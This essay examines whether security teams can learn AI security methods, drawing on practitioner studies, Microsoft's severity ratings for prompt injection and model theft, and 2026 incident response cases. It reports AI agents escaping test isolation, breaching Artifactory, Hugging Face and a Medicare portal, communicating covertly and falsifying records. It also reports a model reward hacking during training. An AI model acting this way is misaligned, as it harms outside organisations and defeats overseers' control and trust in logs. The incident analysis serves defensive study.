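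It also matters why people fail. Suppose a monitoring engineer misses the attack on the email assistant. She may never have heard of prompt injection, or she may know the term but not what an attack looks like or why it works only some of the time. A course might teach her the vocabulary and the technical knowledge. But she may already understand all of this and have no access to the record of the assistant's tool calls, in which case a course won't help and she needs access to the logs.

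### The 2020 baseline

The usual starting point is a study in which Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each one, they spoke to a developer who built machine-learning models and to someone responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 knew about the SDL and had fairly mature machine-learning projects.

Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three of the 25 that gave a usable answer secured their machine-learning systems. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst thought attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about targeted phishing and malware.

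Ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge, so at least half of the cybersecurity organisations lacked it. Experience in security was not enough on its own. But the researchers didn't try to teach anyone, so their figures show little about how quickly these people could have learned.

Just under 90% of the organisations lacked the right tools, though Siva Kumar and colleagues give the count as 25 out of 28 in one place and 22 out of 25 in another. The first count may include three government organisations that didn't answer the question satisfactorily.

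The interviews also showed misplaced trust in suppliers. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to already be secure against attacks on models. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were reasoning from ordinary software, where they assumed that libraries from Google or Facebook had been thoroughly tested for security. Organisations that rented machine learning from a cloud provider tended to expect the provider to handle security. All but two of the 28 organisations used a ready-made framework or a rented service from a supplier.

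In this case, a security habit carried over and did harm. A library's authors can fix errors in their own code, but they don't see the data that a customer later uses to train a model.

The baseline has several weaknesses. The sample contained no start-ups and came mostly from security-sensitive fields in the United States and Europe. The counts are for organisations, so they don't show whether the developer or the security person knew more. The interviews also predate assistants that read email. The researchers asked which attack on a list would hurt most, and the most common choice was data poisoning. The list did not include prompt injection.

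### What later studies found about developers

In most of the later studies, people who build AI, rather than security staff, were asked what they knew about attacks. These studies still help to show what a background in security adds.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant drew the steps a machine-learning project used to turn data into results and marked where an attacker might interfere. The researchers then described specific attacks and asked how these might work in the participant's own project.

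Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. In machine learning, a "backdoor" is usually a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data, but one participant took it to mean a malicious Python library. A security engineer who has used the word in its older sense for years could easily make the same mistake. Another participant started discussing how someone might fool a model and ended up talking about access keys.

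Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned an ordinary defence, such as passwords or encryption, and eight mentioned something that would make an attack on a model harder. Some had adopted such measures for other reasons. Three, for example, had people checking the model's work but didn't think of this as a defence. Four thought that someone else, such as another team or the client, was responsible for dealing with attacks on models, and seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability to carry one out.

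The participants' ratings of their own knowledge didn't reliably reflect what they knew. One claimed to know a lot but was vague about poisoning. Another claimed no knowledge but correctly explained how someone could submit 100,000 images, collect the answers and use them to build a copy of the model. Even the four of the 15 who worked in cybersecurity differed. One had designed a system with attacks on models in mind, while another couldn't yet imagine how one of the best-known attacks would work in real life.

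Fifteen interviews are too few to measure how common any of this is. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up survey of 139 practitioners, mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists. About 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security, 28.7% about the security of machine learning, and 17.3% about all three.

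These percentages and the overlaps that Grosse and colleagues report imply that 25 of the 48 people who knew about security (52%) also knew about machine-learning security, compared with 15 of the other 91 (16%). This fits the idea that one kind of knowledge helps with the other, but people who are curious about attacks may simply study both. Nearly all of the 48 also knew about machine learning, so they weren't typical security staff.

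The survey included a made-up attack to check whether participants would worry about anything that sounded technical. They rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it, so concern is an unreliable sign of understanding. Before naming any attacks, the researchers also asked about security challenges in AI work. Participants mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. That result is a fair argument for relying on existing security teams, which already deal with the ordinary problems.

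The low concern may have reflected low exposure rather than ignorance. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that companies gave outsiders so little access to their models that there was not much to attack. Limiting access in this way doesn't protect an assistant that reads email from strangers, because any of them can send it input.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The two results for cybersecurity had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. However, the researchers ran six tests, and a common correction for multiple tests would require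 a value below about 0.008, which neither result meets. Some of the published percentages, including one of 68%, are also impossible with 12 people. The result agrees with the larger survey but is only weak evidence for it.

### What security staff say now

The best recent evidence about security staff themselves comes from interviews mainly about a different question, how they use language models in their own work. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, red teamers and managers, and all worked in security operations centres, where staff watch for intrusions and respond to them.

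The researchers gave participants a list of five risks to discuss, including invented answers and leaks of private data. They deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept bringing them up. This is a change from 2020, when a security analyst could call attacks on models futuristic.

The two groups aren't directly comparable, though. Thurner and colleagues accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models and turned away three who had none. People who volunteer for a 90-minute interview on language models probably also know more about them than their typical colleague does. Also, a person may be able to name prompt injection as a risk but not find it in a product or recognise it in a log.

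Larger surveys suggest that many security teams still feel short of skills. ISC2 (2025), a professional body that certifies security staff, surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers in May and June 2025. Of these, 95% reported at least one skills gap, and AI and cloud security were the skills most in demand, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* (2025). MeriTalk reports that 59% called their own teams' shortages critical or significant.

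ISC2 has some stake in demand for qualifications, but its sample is far larger than in any of the interview studies. A manager who wants "AI skills" may be looking for someone who can use a language model to sort alerts, which is different from testing the email assistant. The 95% figure also covers skills gaps of every kind. The survey is good evidence that security teams have little spare expertise, but we can infer little from it about how well they would learn to test AI.

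ISC2 reports in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that respondents now consider critical skills a more important need than extra people. That is mildly encouraging for retraining existing staff, although a team short of both skills and people may struggle to release anyone for a course.

### Who owns AI security?

A security team is more likely to learn AI methods if the work is clearly its job. Survey results conflict on who has that job, partly because the surveys cover different things.

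Acuvity, which sells AI security products, found that chief information officers led AI security at 29% of organisations, according to Security Magazine. Chief data officers led it at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15%, and chief information security officers (CISOs), who normally run security, at only 14.5%. A March 2026 survey, announced in a press release on Business Wire, asked who was responsible for the identity and access of AI agents. Of the respondents, 28% named security teams, 21% developers, and 19% IT. Only 9% named the identity team, which normally does this work.

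I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, but in both surveys no group was in charge at even a third of organisations. That should worry people on every side of the argument. An existing team can't simply take over work that belongs to the chief data officer, and a central AI security group may find that each company division sends it to a different department.

According to IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee. A committee can decide who should test the email assistant, but its members won't necessarily know how.

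IANS, a research firm that advises security leaders, also surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 with the recruitment firm Artico Search. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* reports that the CISOs were more confident about handling AI risk over the next two years when they had clear ownership, control of a budget and enough staff. The CISOs rated their own situation, so clear ownership may make them more confident without making their teams more capable.

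### Which gaps can training close?

Vocabulary is probably the easiest gap to close. An engineer can learn in an hour that a "backdoor" may be in the training data, and the security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed seem to have picked up several terms without a formal programme. The AI specialists may also need to learn security terms. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and only seven as focused on safety or security. Most of the 22 were doctoral students, so company teams may have a different mix.

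Kakkad and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of training. They gave 15 university students two hacking exercises, each with a 15-minute limit. In the harder one, the students fed misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a product, which showed them how poisoning works. The students answered the same attitude questions before and after the exercises. Afterwards, more of them thought that machine learning and security were related, and more thought that such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning.

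Ten of the 15 students specialised in information security, so they were reasonably similar to junior security staff. But the before-and-after questions measured their opinions rather than their abilities. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just spent half an hour on an exercise may give the answers they think its designers want.

Technical knowledge is harder to assess because only some of it carries over. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) proposes dividing the work by where an attack happens. Network and IT security staff would protect the server that runs a model and the connections to it. An attacker who controls the server can change the model's answer without fooling the model, so ordinary access control and intrusion detection are the right defences. Data scientists would handle weaknesses in the model itself, and the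 two groups would share the defence against attackers who send repeated queries to learn how the model behaves.

This division is a proposal. Prompt injection fits it badly because the malicious email arrives through the proper channel, on a server nobody has broken into.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of input checks and patches across modern machine learning, beyond the email assistant. Training would therefore have to teach security staff some new methods and when to distrust their usual ones.

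Courses that could do this already exist. Portland State University taught one on language models and security twice in 2024, and *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) makes the materials public. The course was designed for students, but a company could adapt it. Companies also report training their staff, as Microsoft's attendance figures show. According to SecurityBrief, 65% of organisations with comprehensive AI governance said they trained staff on AI tools, in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in partnership with Google Cloud. That training may not cover how to attack such tools.

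No published study seems to have tested security staff on AI attacks before and after training, so no measurements yet show that they learn quickly.

Security teams also need access to AI systems, which training can't provide. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues called machine-learning systems "illegible" to security analysts, who couldn't see how the systems were operating. A more recent Cloud Security Alliance survey of financial-services organisations suggests that the problem persists. Business Wire reports that 20% knew of at least one AI security incident and another 21% weren't sure whether they had had any. Anjuna, a security software company, commissioned the survey.

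Some of the unsure organisations may have had good logs that nobody could interpret, and others may have had capable analysts but no logs. The difference matters to a company with a limited budget, because a course can teach staff to interpret logs, but engineers have to change the product to add them.

### A study that would test security staff

A useful experiment would separate the effect of training from the effect of access to logs and tool calls. Researchers could recruit security engineers from several companies and randomly choose half of them to take a short course immediately. The rest would take it after the experiment, which would make it easier to persuade employers to join. Within each half, the researchers would randomly give some engineers the full logs and tool calls of the systems they were testing, and give the others only the replies a user would see.

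Everyone would examine several small products before the course and a different but equally difficult set afterwards. One might be an email assistant that follows hidden instructions, and another might have an ordinary flaw in its login page. A few should have no planted flaws, because otherwise a course that only made people more suspicious would look like a success. The people marking the results shouldn't know who took the course.

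The products would need to resemble real ones. An easier option is to use existing puzzles, such as the 30 in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people. The puzzles provide a clear score, and the results are weak evidence that existing skills help. Automated attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones, but only about 5% of users automated anything. Many security testers already know how to write scripts to automate attacks. However, the people who automated may already have been better attackers, and Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which sells AI red-teaming tools. Such puzzles would be a reasonable test of attack skills but would not test design review or monitoring.

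The experiment would have to be much larger than the studies so far. Suppose 30% of untrained engineers would find the hidden-instruction attack and the course raised this to 50%. The researchers would need about 93 engineers in each group, or 186 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether the course helps more when engineers also have the logs would require even more people.

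A group of AI specialists should examine the same products for comparison, since engineers who improve from finding 30% of the flaws to 50% would be close to specialists who find 55% but far behind specialists who find 95%. The researchers should test everyone again after six months, using at least one type of attack that became public after the course. If the trained engineers did nearly as well as the specialists on the familiar attacks but much worse on the new one, a company could give them routine testing and keep a central group to study new attacks and update the course. If the logs helped more than the course did, the company should probably pay for better logging first.

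## Who acts when a flaw or an incident appears

Suppose a well-trained engineer with complete logs finds that the company's email assistant forwards contracts to strangers. The company is no safer until someone changes the assistant or switches it off. Large companies usually know who should fix an ordinary software flaw. But when the fault is in a model's behaviour, the engineer might report it to the security response team, the responsible-AI office, the assistant's developers or the company that trained the model, and each could reasonably pass it to another.

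### From a report to a reproduced fault

A response team normally receives a report of a vulnerability, reproduces the fault, decides how severe it is, makes sure the developers repair it, and tells the people affected.

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders discovered that AI agents had taken over Artifactory, which OpenAI ran in its research systems to distribute software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and later helped it reproduce several flaws and check the patches. Nobody had to argue about whether this was a vulnerability or who should repair it, but deciding what to do about the agents was much harder.

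A customer who gets a strange summary from the email assistant can't easily tell an attack from a mistake. Microsoft's Security Response Center accepts reports of both security flaws and most kinds of harmful content, so the customer doesn't have to choose, but someone at the company still has to sort them. Microsoft processed over 11,000 submissions to the centre in 2025, or about 30 a day. It doesn't say how many concerned AI, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI products fail.

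Reproducing the fault takes more information than usual. A tester needs the whole conversation, the contents of the mailbox, anything the assistant remembered from earlier use and the exact version of the model. If the company has updated the model since the report, failed attempts are even harder to interpret. A response team can reduce this confusion by keeping old versions available and asking reporters how many attempts they made and how many worked.

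### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

A bug bar helps with the third step, because two engineers should give the same report the same rating. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues* generally reserves "Critical" for problems such as a leak of sensitive information, and gives a system that becomes unusable with no known workaround as an example of "Important".

The AI version began with specialists, when Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the SDL's bug bar for a Microsoft working group on AI engineering. In August 2023 the response centre added AI to its own severity ratings, as it announced in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The specialists' guidance took almost four years to become part of the existing response team's own published rules.

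The current ratings from Microsoft include these:

| Kind of flaw | What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but only if the user does something, such as clicking | Important |
| Model theft | Copy a model whose design or weights (the numbers it learned in training) are confidential | Critical |
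| Membership inference | Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |

These ratings depend on what the attacker gains, so a response engineer can apply most of them without knowing why the model followed the attacker's instruction. Microsoft does the same for ordinary software when someone can combine a Windows flaw with an intended feature to do worse damage, rating the flaw by the worse result. The email assistant's flaw is similar because the hidden instruction would do little harm without the assistant's legitimate ability to send files.

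A reviewer would still have to decide whether asking for a summary counts as "doing something". It probably shouldn't, because the employee was using the product normally.

The response centre considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its table gives no success rates, so an injection that steals a contract once in 200 attempts matches the same description as one that works every time. Rating both as Critical is defensible, because an attacker can send 200 emails, but a triage team with a long queue would want to know how often each one works.

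The larger gap is in safety, where Microsoft assigns no severity to reports of harmful content. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based partly on how detailed the model's answer was and how easily anyone could find the same information elsewhere. A responder with forty in-scope reports therefore has no published order for handling them.

An accident fits Microsoft's classification even less well. If the assistant misreads a request and sends the contract to the wrong client, the prompt injection rows don't apply because there is no attacker, and the contract isn't harmful content. Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted problems at its discretion, which allows someone to take the case but doesn't require anyone to.

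### Who repairs a model?

Microsoft usually repairs Windows through a security update on the second Tuesday of the month, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*. To repair the email assistant, the response team may have to work with three groups. The assistant's developers could remove its permission to send files, perhaps the same day. The platform team could adjust the shared filter. The people who train the model could make it less likely to obey strangers, but that would take longer, and they may work for another company. The response team has to specify which of these repairs must be finished before it can close the case.

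Some repairs are possible only during training, so a product team cannot make them with a patch. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how they went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

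Anthropic's training staff also had a triage problem familiar to security teams. By spring they were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found faults in over 10% of those in use. Even with new checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, leaving faulty tasks in use. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

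METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed that companies go further by logging every case in which an agent clearly violates its users' or developers' intentions, and investigating the most serious ones for the "motives" behind the behaviour, The Decoder reports. In an ordinary review, investigators would look for the control that failed, but fixing that control may not stop the agent from trying to get around others.

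An incident leaves much less time to settle these questions, so companies write playbooks that set out in advance what each department must do. In 2025 Microsoft formalised such playbooks across 13 topics and several departments. A good playbook for the email assistant would name who can switch off file sending at night and who calls a client whose contract has leaked. The number of topics doesn't show whether staff have practised using the playbooks.

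### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It ran the test in its own research system, which its engineers had meant to isolate from the internet.

OpenAI's account shows that its staff had several chances to act earlier:

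- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced the activity to a cyber test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. They took it offline the same day, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
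- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.

Hugging Face therefore heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in began, but only a day after the alert that exposed it. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

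OpenAI doesn't say which team made the observation in May, and the on-call staff in June did connect the alert to the test, so it isn't clear that researchers saw the danger and security staff didn't. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. A plausible reason is that they took signs of hacking to mean the hacking test was working.

The response on 5 July was good by ordinary standards. Responders preserved the evidence, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and notified the developer. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. They repaired the software but did not change the agents' behaviour, and within a day of the tests resuming, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

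This case supports having AI researchers and security responders work on the same incident together. A person who knew about both the May observation and the July takeover would have had a much better reason to keep the tests closed. The case is weaker evidence for merging the departments, because a merged team can also fail to pass on a message and might have given the same advice on 27 June.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, saying in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach.

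OpenAI is expanding its existing plan for AI safety incidents with a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not intend. The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The company has also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, but has not said how many.

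The most concrete change is that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July they took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI describes the new limit in connection with alerts from systems that monitor a model's reasoning, but June's alert came from a network security tool, so the limit might not have applied to it.

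OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it doesn't say whether they checked its account of who knew what. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a separate outside investigation that concentrated on the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their scope didn't include OpenAI's investigation process or planned changes.

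Their work does show what such an investigation requires. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person almost 15 working weeks to read at 30 seconds each. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record. A responder who normally trusts system logs would need help from someone who knew to check for this.

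### Anthropic's 150 engineers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The outside organisation that ran the test environment had left internet access open by mistake. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

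In the first three cases, neither of the two organisations involved was clearly responsible for watching the model. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It didn't say in its post when the owners of the affected systems learned what had happened, so we can't compare its speed with OpenAI's.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for them. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to check its setup before each test, tell the model what it may access, and monitor the model continuously. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor should end the test and alert a person. These rules make it much clearer who should act first, at least where the outside testers agree to follow them.

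In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers switched to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks each on this, they contributed about 29 years of work.

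The effort resembles Microsoft's 2002 halt to Windows development. It shows that an existing security team can direct a lot of AI-related work when senior management lets it interrupt other plans. However, Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. The engineers reduced access to model weights and blocked unnecessary network traffic inside the company, but the July incidents came from a system that someone else ran.

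Anthropic concludes that its internal security did not contribute to those incidents. That is true if "internal security" covers only the company's own network. But the same post calls the incidents a failure of operational security, and a security team responsible for every place where an unreleased model runs would have had a reason to inspect the outside environment. A research group with that responsibility might have inspected it too, so the case is better evidence about how far the responsibility should extend than about which department should have it.

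### Eighty-three days to notify Medicare's operator

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from official emails and text messages.

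OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The team told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day. Hugging Face had already announced a breach and could match stolen credentials with the ones OpenAI found, whereas nobody in Australia was asking questions. OpenAI was also working through many cases, and has now informed more than 100 organisations about such incidents. Even so, it could have sent a short warning that an agent had got into the server before finishing its investigation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary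 inquiry that it was better to notify people with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

In September OpenAI also set deadlines for making incidents public. They are six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to a ministerial adviser's email quoted by Information Age. The deadlines would do little to prevent another long delay if OpenAI could classify a case as needing more than a minor investigation.

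The warning then went through the ordinary vulnerability process. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's security staff saw it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began validating it on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline.

This was reasonable for a vulnerability, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records and the fault was in an ordinary web service. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. The investigation he described will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

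The low rating reflected how much damage the flaw had allowed and didn't account for the fact that an AI system had broken into a government website without anyone telling it to. Australia's AI Safety Institute could have helped with this, but it heard about the breach only on 19 September, after an adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that his staff had concentrated on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and looking for further intrusion. OpenAI's responders had done much the same on 5 July. In both cases security staff did their usual work well, but nobody had told them when to call an AI specialist.

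### Giving someone the power to stop

A company could give the power to stop an AI system to its researchers, its security staff or a central AI group. The researchers who run a test know what normal behaviour looks like, but they lose their own work if the test stops. Security staff are on call at night but may not recognise abnormal behaviour. A central AI group understands both AI behaviour and security, but it may be too small to cover every hour. Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours, and those people would have little time left for testing.

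OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible compromise because it doesn't require the responder to understand the model. If nobody can show in time that the alert is false, the activity stops and the specialists can look at it in the morning. This causes some unnecessary pauses. Suppose a company has 20 severe alerts a month, 18 of them false, and its responders can clear half of the false ones in time. It will pause nine harmless activities a month. That is tolerable for research tests, but customers would object if their email assistant disappeared that often. For a product, the responder needs a way to turn off file sending while leaving the summaries running.

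These incidents can't show which arrangement works best. We know about them because they went badly, and companies rarely publish the alerts that separate teams handled well. They also come from AI developers' tests of their own models, often with safeguards reduced, and not from a software company's finished product. OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed so much at once that if they had fewer incidents in 2027, we couldn't tell which change helped.

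Drills would be more informative. A company could plant a harmless copy of the hidden-instruction attack in several products, some with an AI specialist on the response rota and some without, and time how long the alert takes to reach someone who can turn off file sending. It should start some drills on a Friday afternoon.

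## Why organisations resist or dilute the methods

Courses and tools can supply missing knowledge, but they help much less if the main obstacle is incentives. Suppose a drill shows that an alert about the email assistant reaches the right engineer within ten minutes. She may still leave the assistant's file-sending feature on because the sales team is demonstrating it to a large customer on Monday. She knows what to do and has the power to do it, but she expects more trouble from switching the feature off than from leaving it on.

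If delaying the assistant's launch by two weeks to remove a flaw would cost the company $100,000, and launching on time carries a 2% chance of a leak that would cost $10 million, the company should delay, because the expected loss from launching on time is $200,000. A manager who thinks the chance is 0.1% will expect to lose only $10,000 and will launch, a mistake that training could correct. But a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, and who will probably have changed teams before any leak, may launch even knowing the chance is 2%.

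### What red teamers in China described

The most direct evidence comes from *Organization Matters* (2025), for which Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or did closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions and based their main counts on the other 15. These participants worked for technology companies, outside testing firms, government projects and universities.

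Eleven said that red teaming began after the developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release. By then, fixing a serious flaw may mean redesigning a product that the company has already paid for. Ren and colleagues describe three patterns that weaken the work: organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

A company resists when it refuses or delays the changes that a finding requires. One contractor's team tested weather-prediction software and got far enough into its back end to pause the sensors linked to the AI system. The team also produced fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, which the leaders at first thought they could use to promote the product on social media. When it became clear that the flaw was in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not repair it, the leaders became furious and ordered the testers to stop.

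Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The two contractors may have been describing the same project, since both mentioned weather software and a red team of six. Testing firms also depend on repeat business, so a company's own staff might have resisted such pressure for longer. Still, a course on AI attacks would not have helped in the weather case, because the leaders seem to have stopped the test when they understood the results.

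A third participant tested an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. The early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. In this case, the director could not waive the standard because Apple had set it.

Inertia means that a red team finds little because its working environment discourages a thorough search. One participant explained that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in the ways those colleagues expect. Another, an outside expert on a government chatbot, recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations. The manager reasoned that the engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online, but testers could confirm this only by trying those attacks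 again.

Some inertia comes from a lack of knowledge. Psychologists who advised the developers of a therapy chatbot knew their own field but not how generative AI works. Their questionnaires were sound, but some users found them confusing or unsatisfying when an AI system asked the questions.

"Mediocracy" means doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. Testers of the government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any. At a social media company, four testers divided up a similar list and did not discuss risks beyond it. Neither test would show whether a product follows instructions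 in a stranger's email.

The study also contains evidence that better tools would help. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red teaming but avoided the available tools, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. When one contractor showed his team that ChatGPT could write many versions of a piece of false information, everyone adopted the method. The interviews took place before Microsoft released RAMPART, so they don't show how testers would receive newer tools.

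These findings call for some caution. Five of the 15 participants were university researchers, including the one who described how closeness to developers narrows a tester's attacks. More than half had under a year's experience and may have been too new to see a company act on an unwelcome finding. Their work was mostly about harmful content. The study included only people who had handled harmful AI output, and excluded two who tested AI systems in textile factories. The lists of sensitive terms also reflect Chinese regulation, and the accounts of the disputes come from the testers.

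Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers from the start of development, when changes are still easy to make. This should reduce resistance, but it would also bring testers closer to developers, which they give as one reason for inertia. A company could avoid this conflict by having one specialist advise on the design and another attack the finished product.

### What happened to responsible-AI staff

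Researchers have studied these problems for longer among people who work on AI ethics and fairness. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, explain many of them as decoupling, meaning gaps between an organisation's policies, its practices and their results. A company may adopt a policy while its staff carry on as before. Less obviously, staff may follow a policy that does little to achieve its purpose.

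A company might require every team to test its agents for prompt injection. If the email assistant's developers never run the test, an auditor can detect this by looking for missing records. But the developers might instead run the test three times, record a pass and release an assistant that leaks a contract once in fifty attempts. They have then followed the policy without making customers any safer, and the auditor will find complete records.

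Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. They approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have had stronger complaints than most, though the people with the most to lose may have declined.

Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but less willing to act on a recommendation that threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set the dates partly to beat investors' expectations. One former employee recalled that nobody was hostile, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch.

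Company targets made this worse. An intern at a business that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships that the ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. A reorganisation could also separate a product team from its security champion or from the specialist who answers the champion's questions.

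It isn't always possible to tell ignorance from a bad incentive. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that fairness problems rarely arose because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. He may not have known about the criticism, or he may have had an incentive not to look for it.

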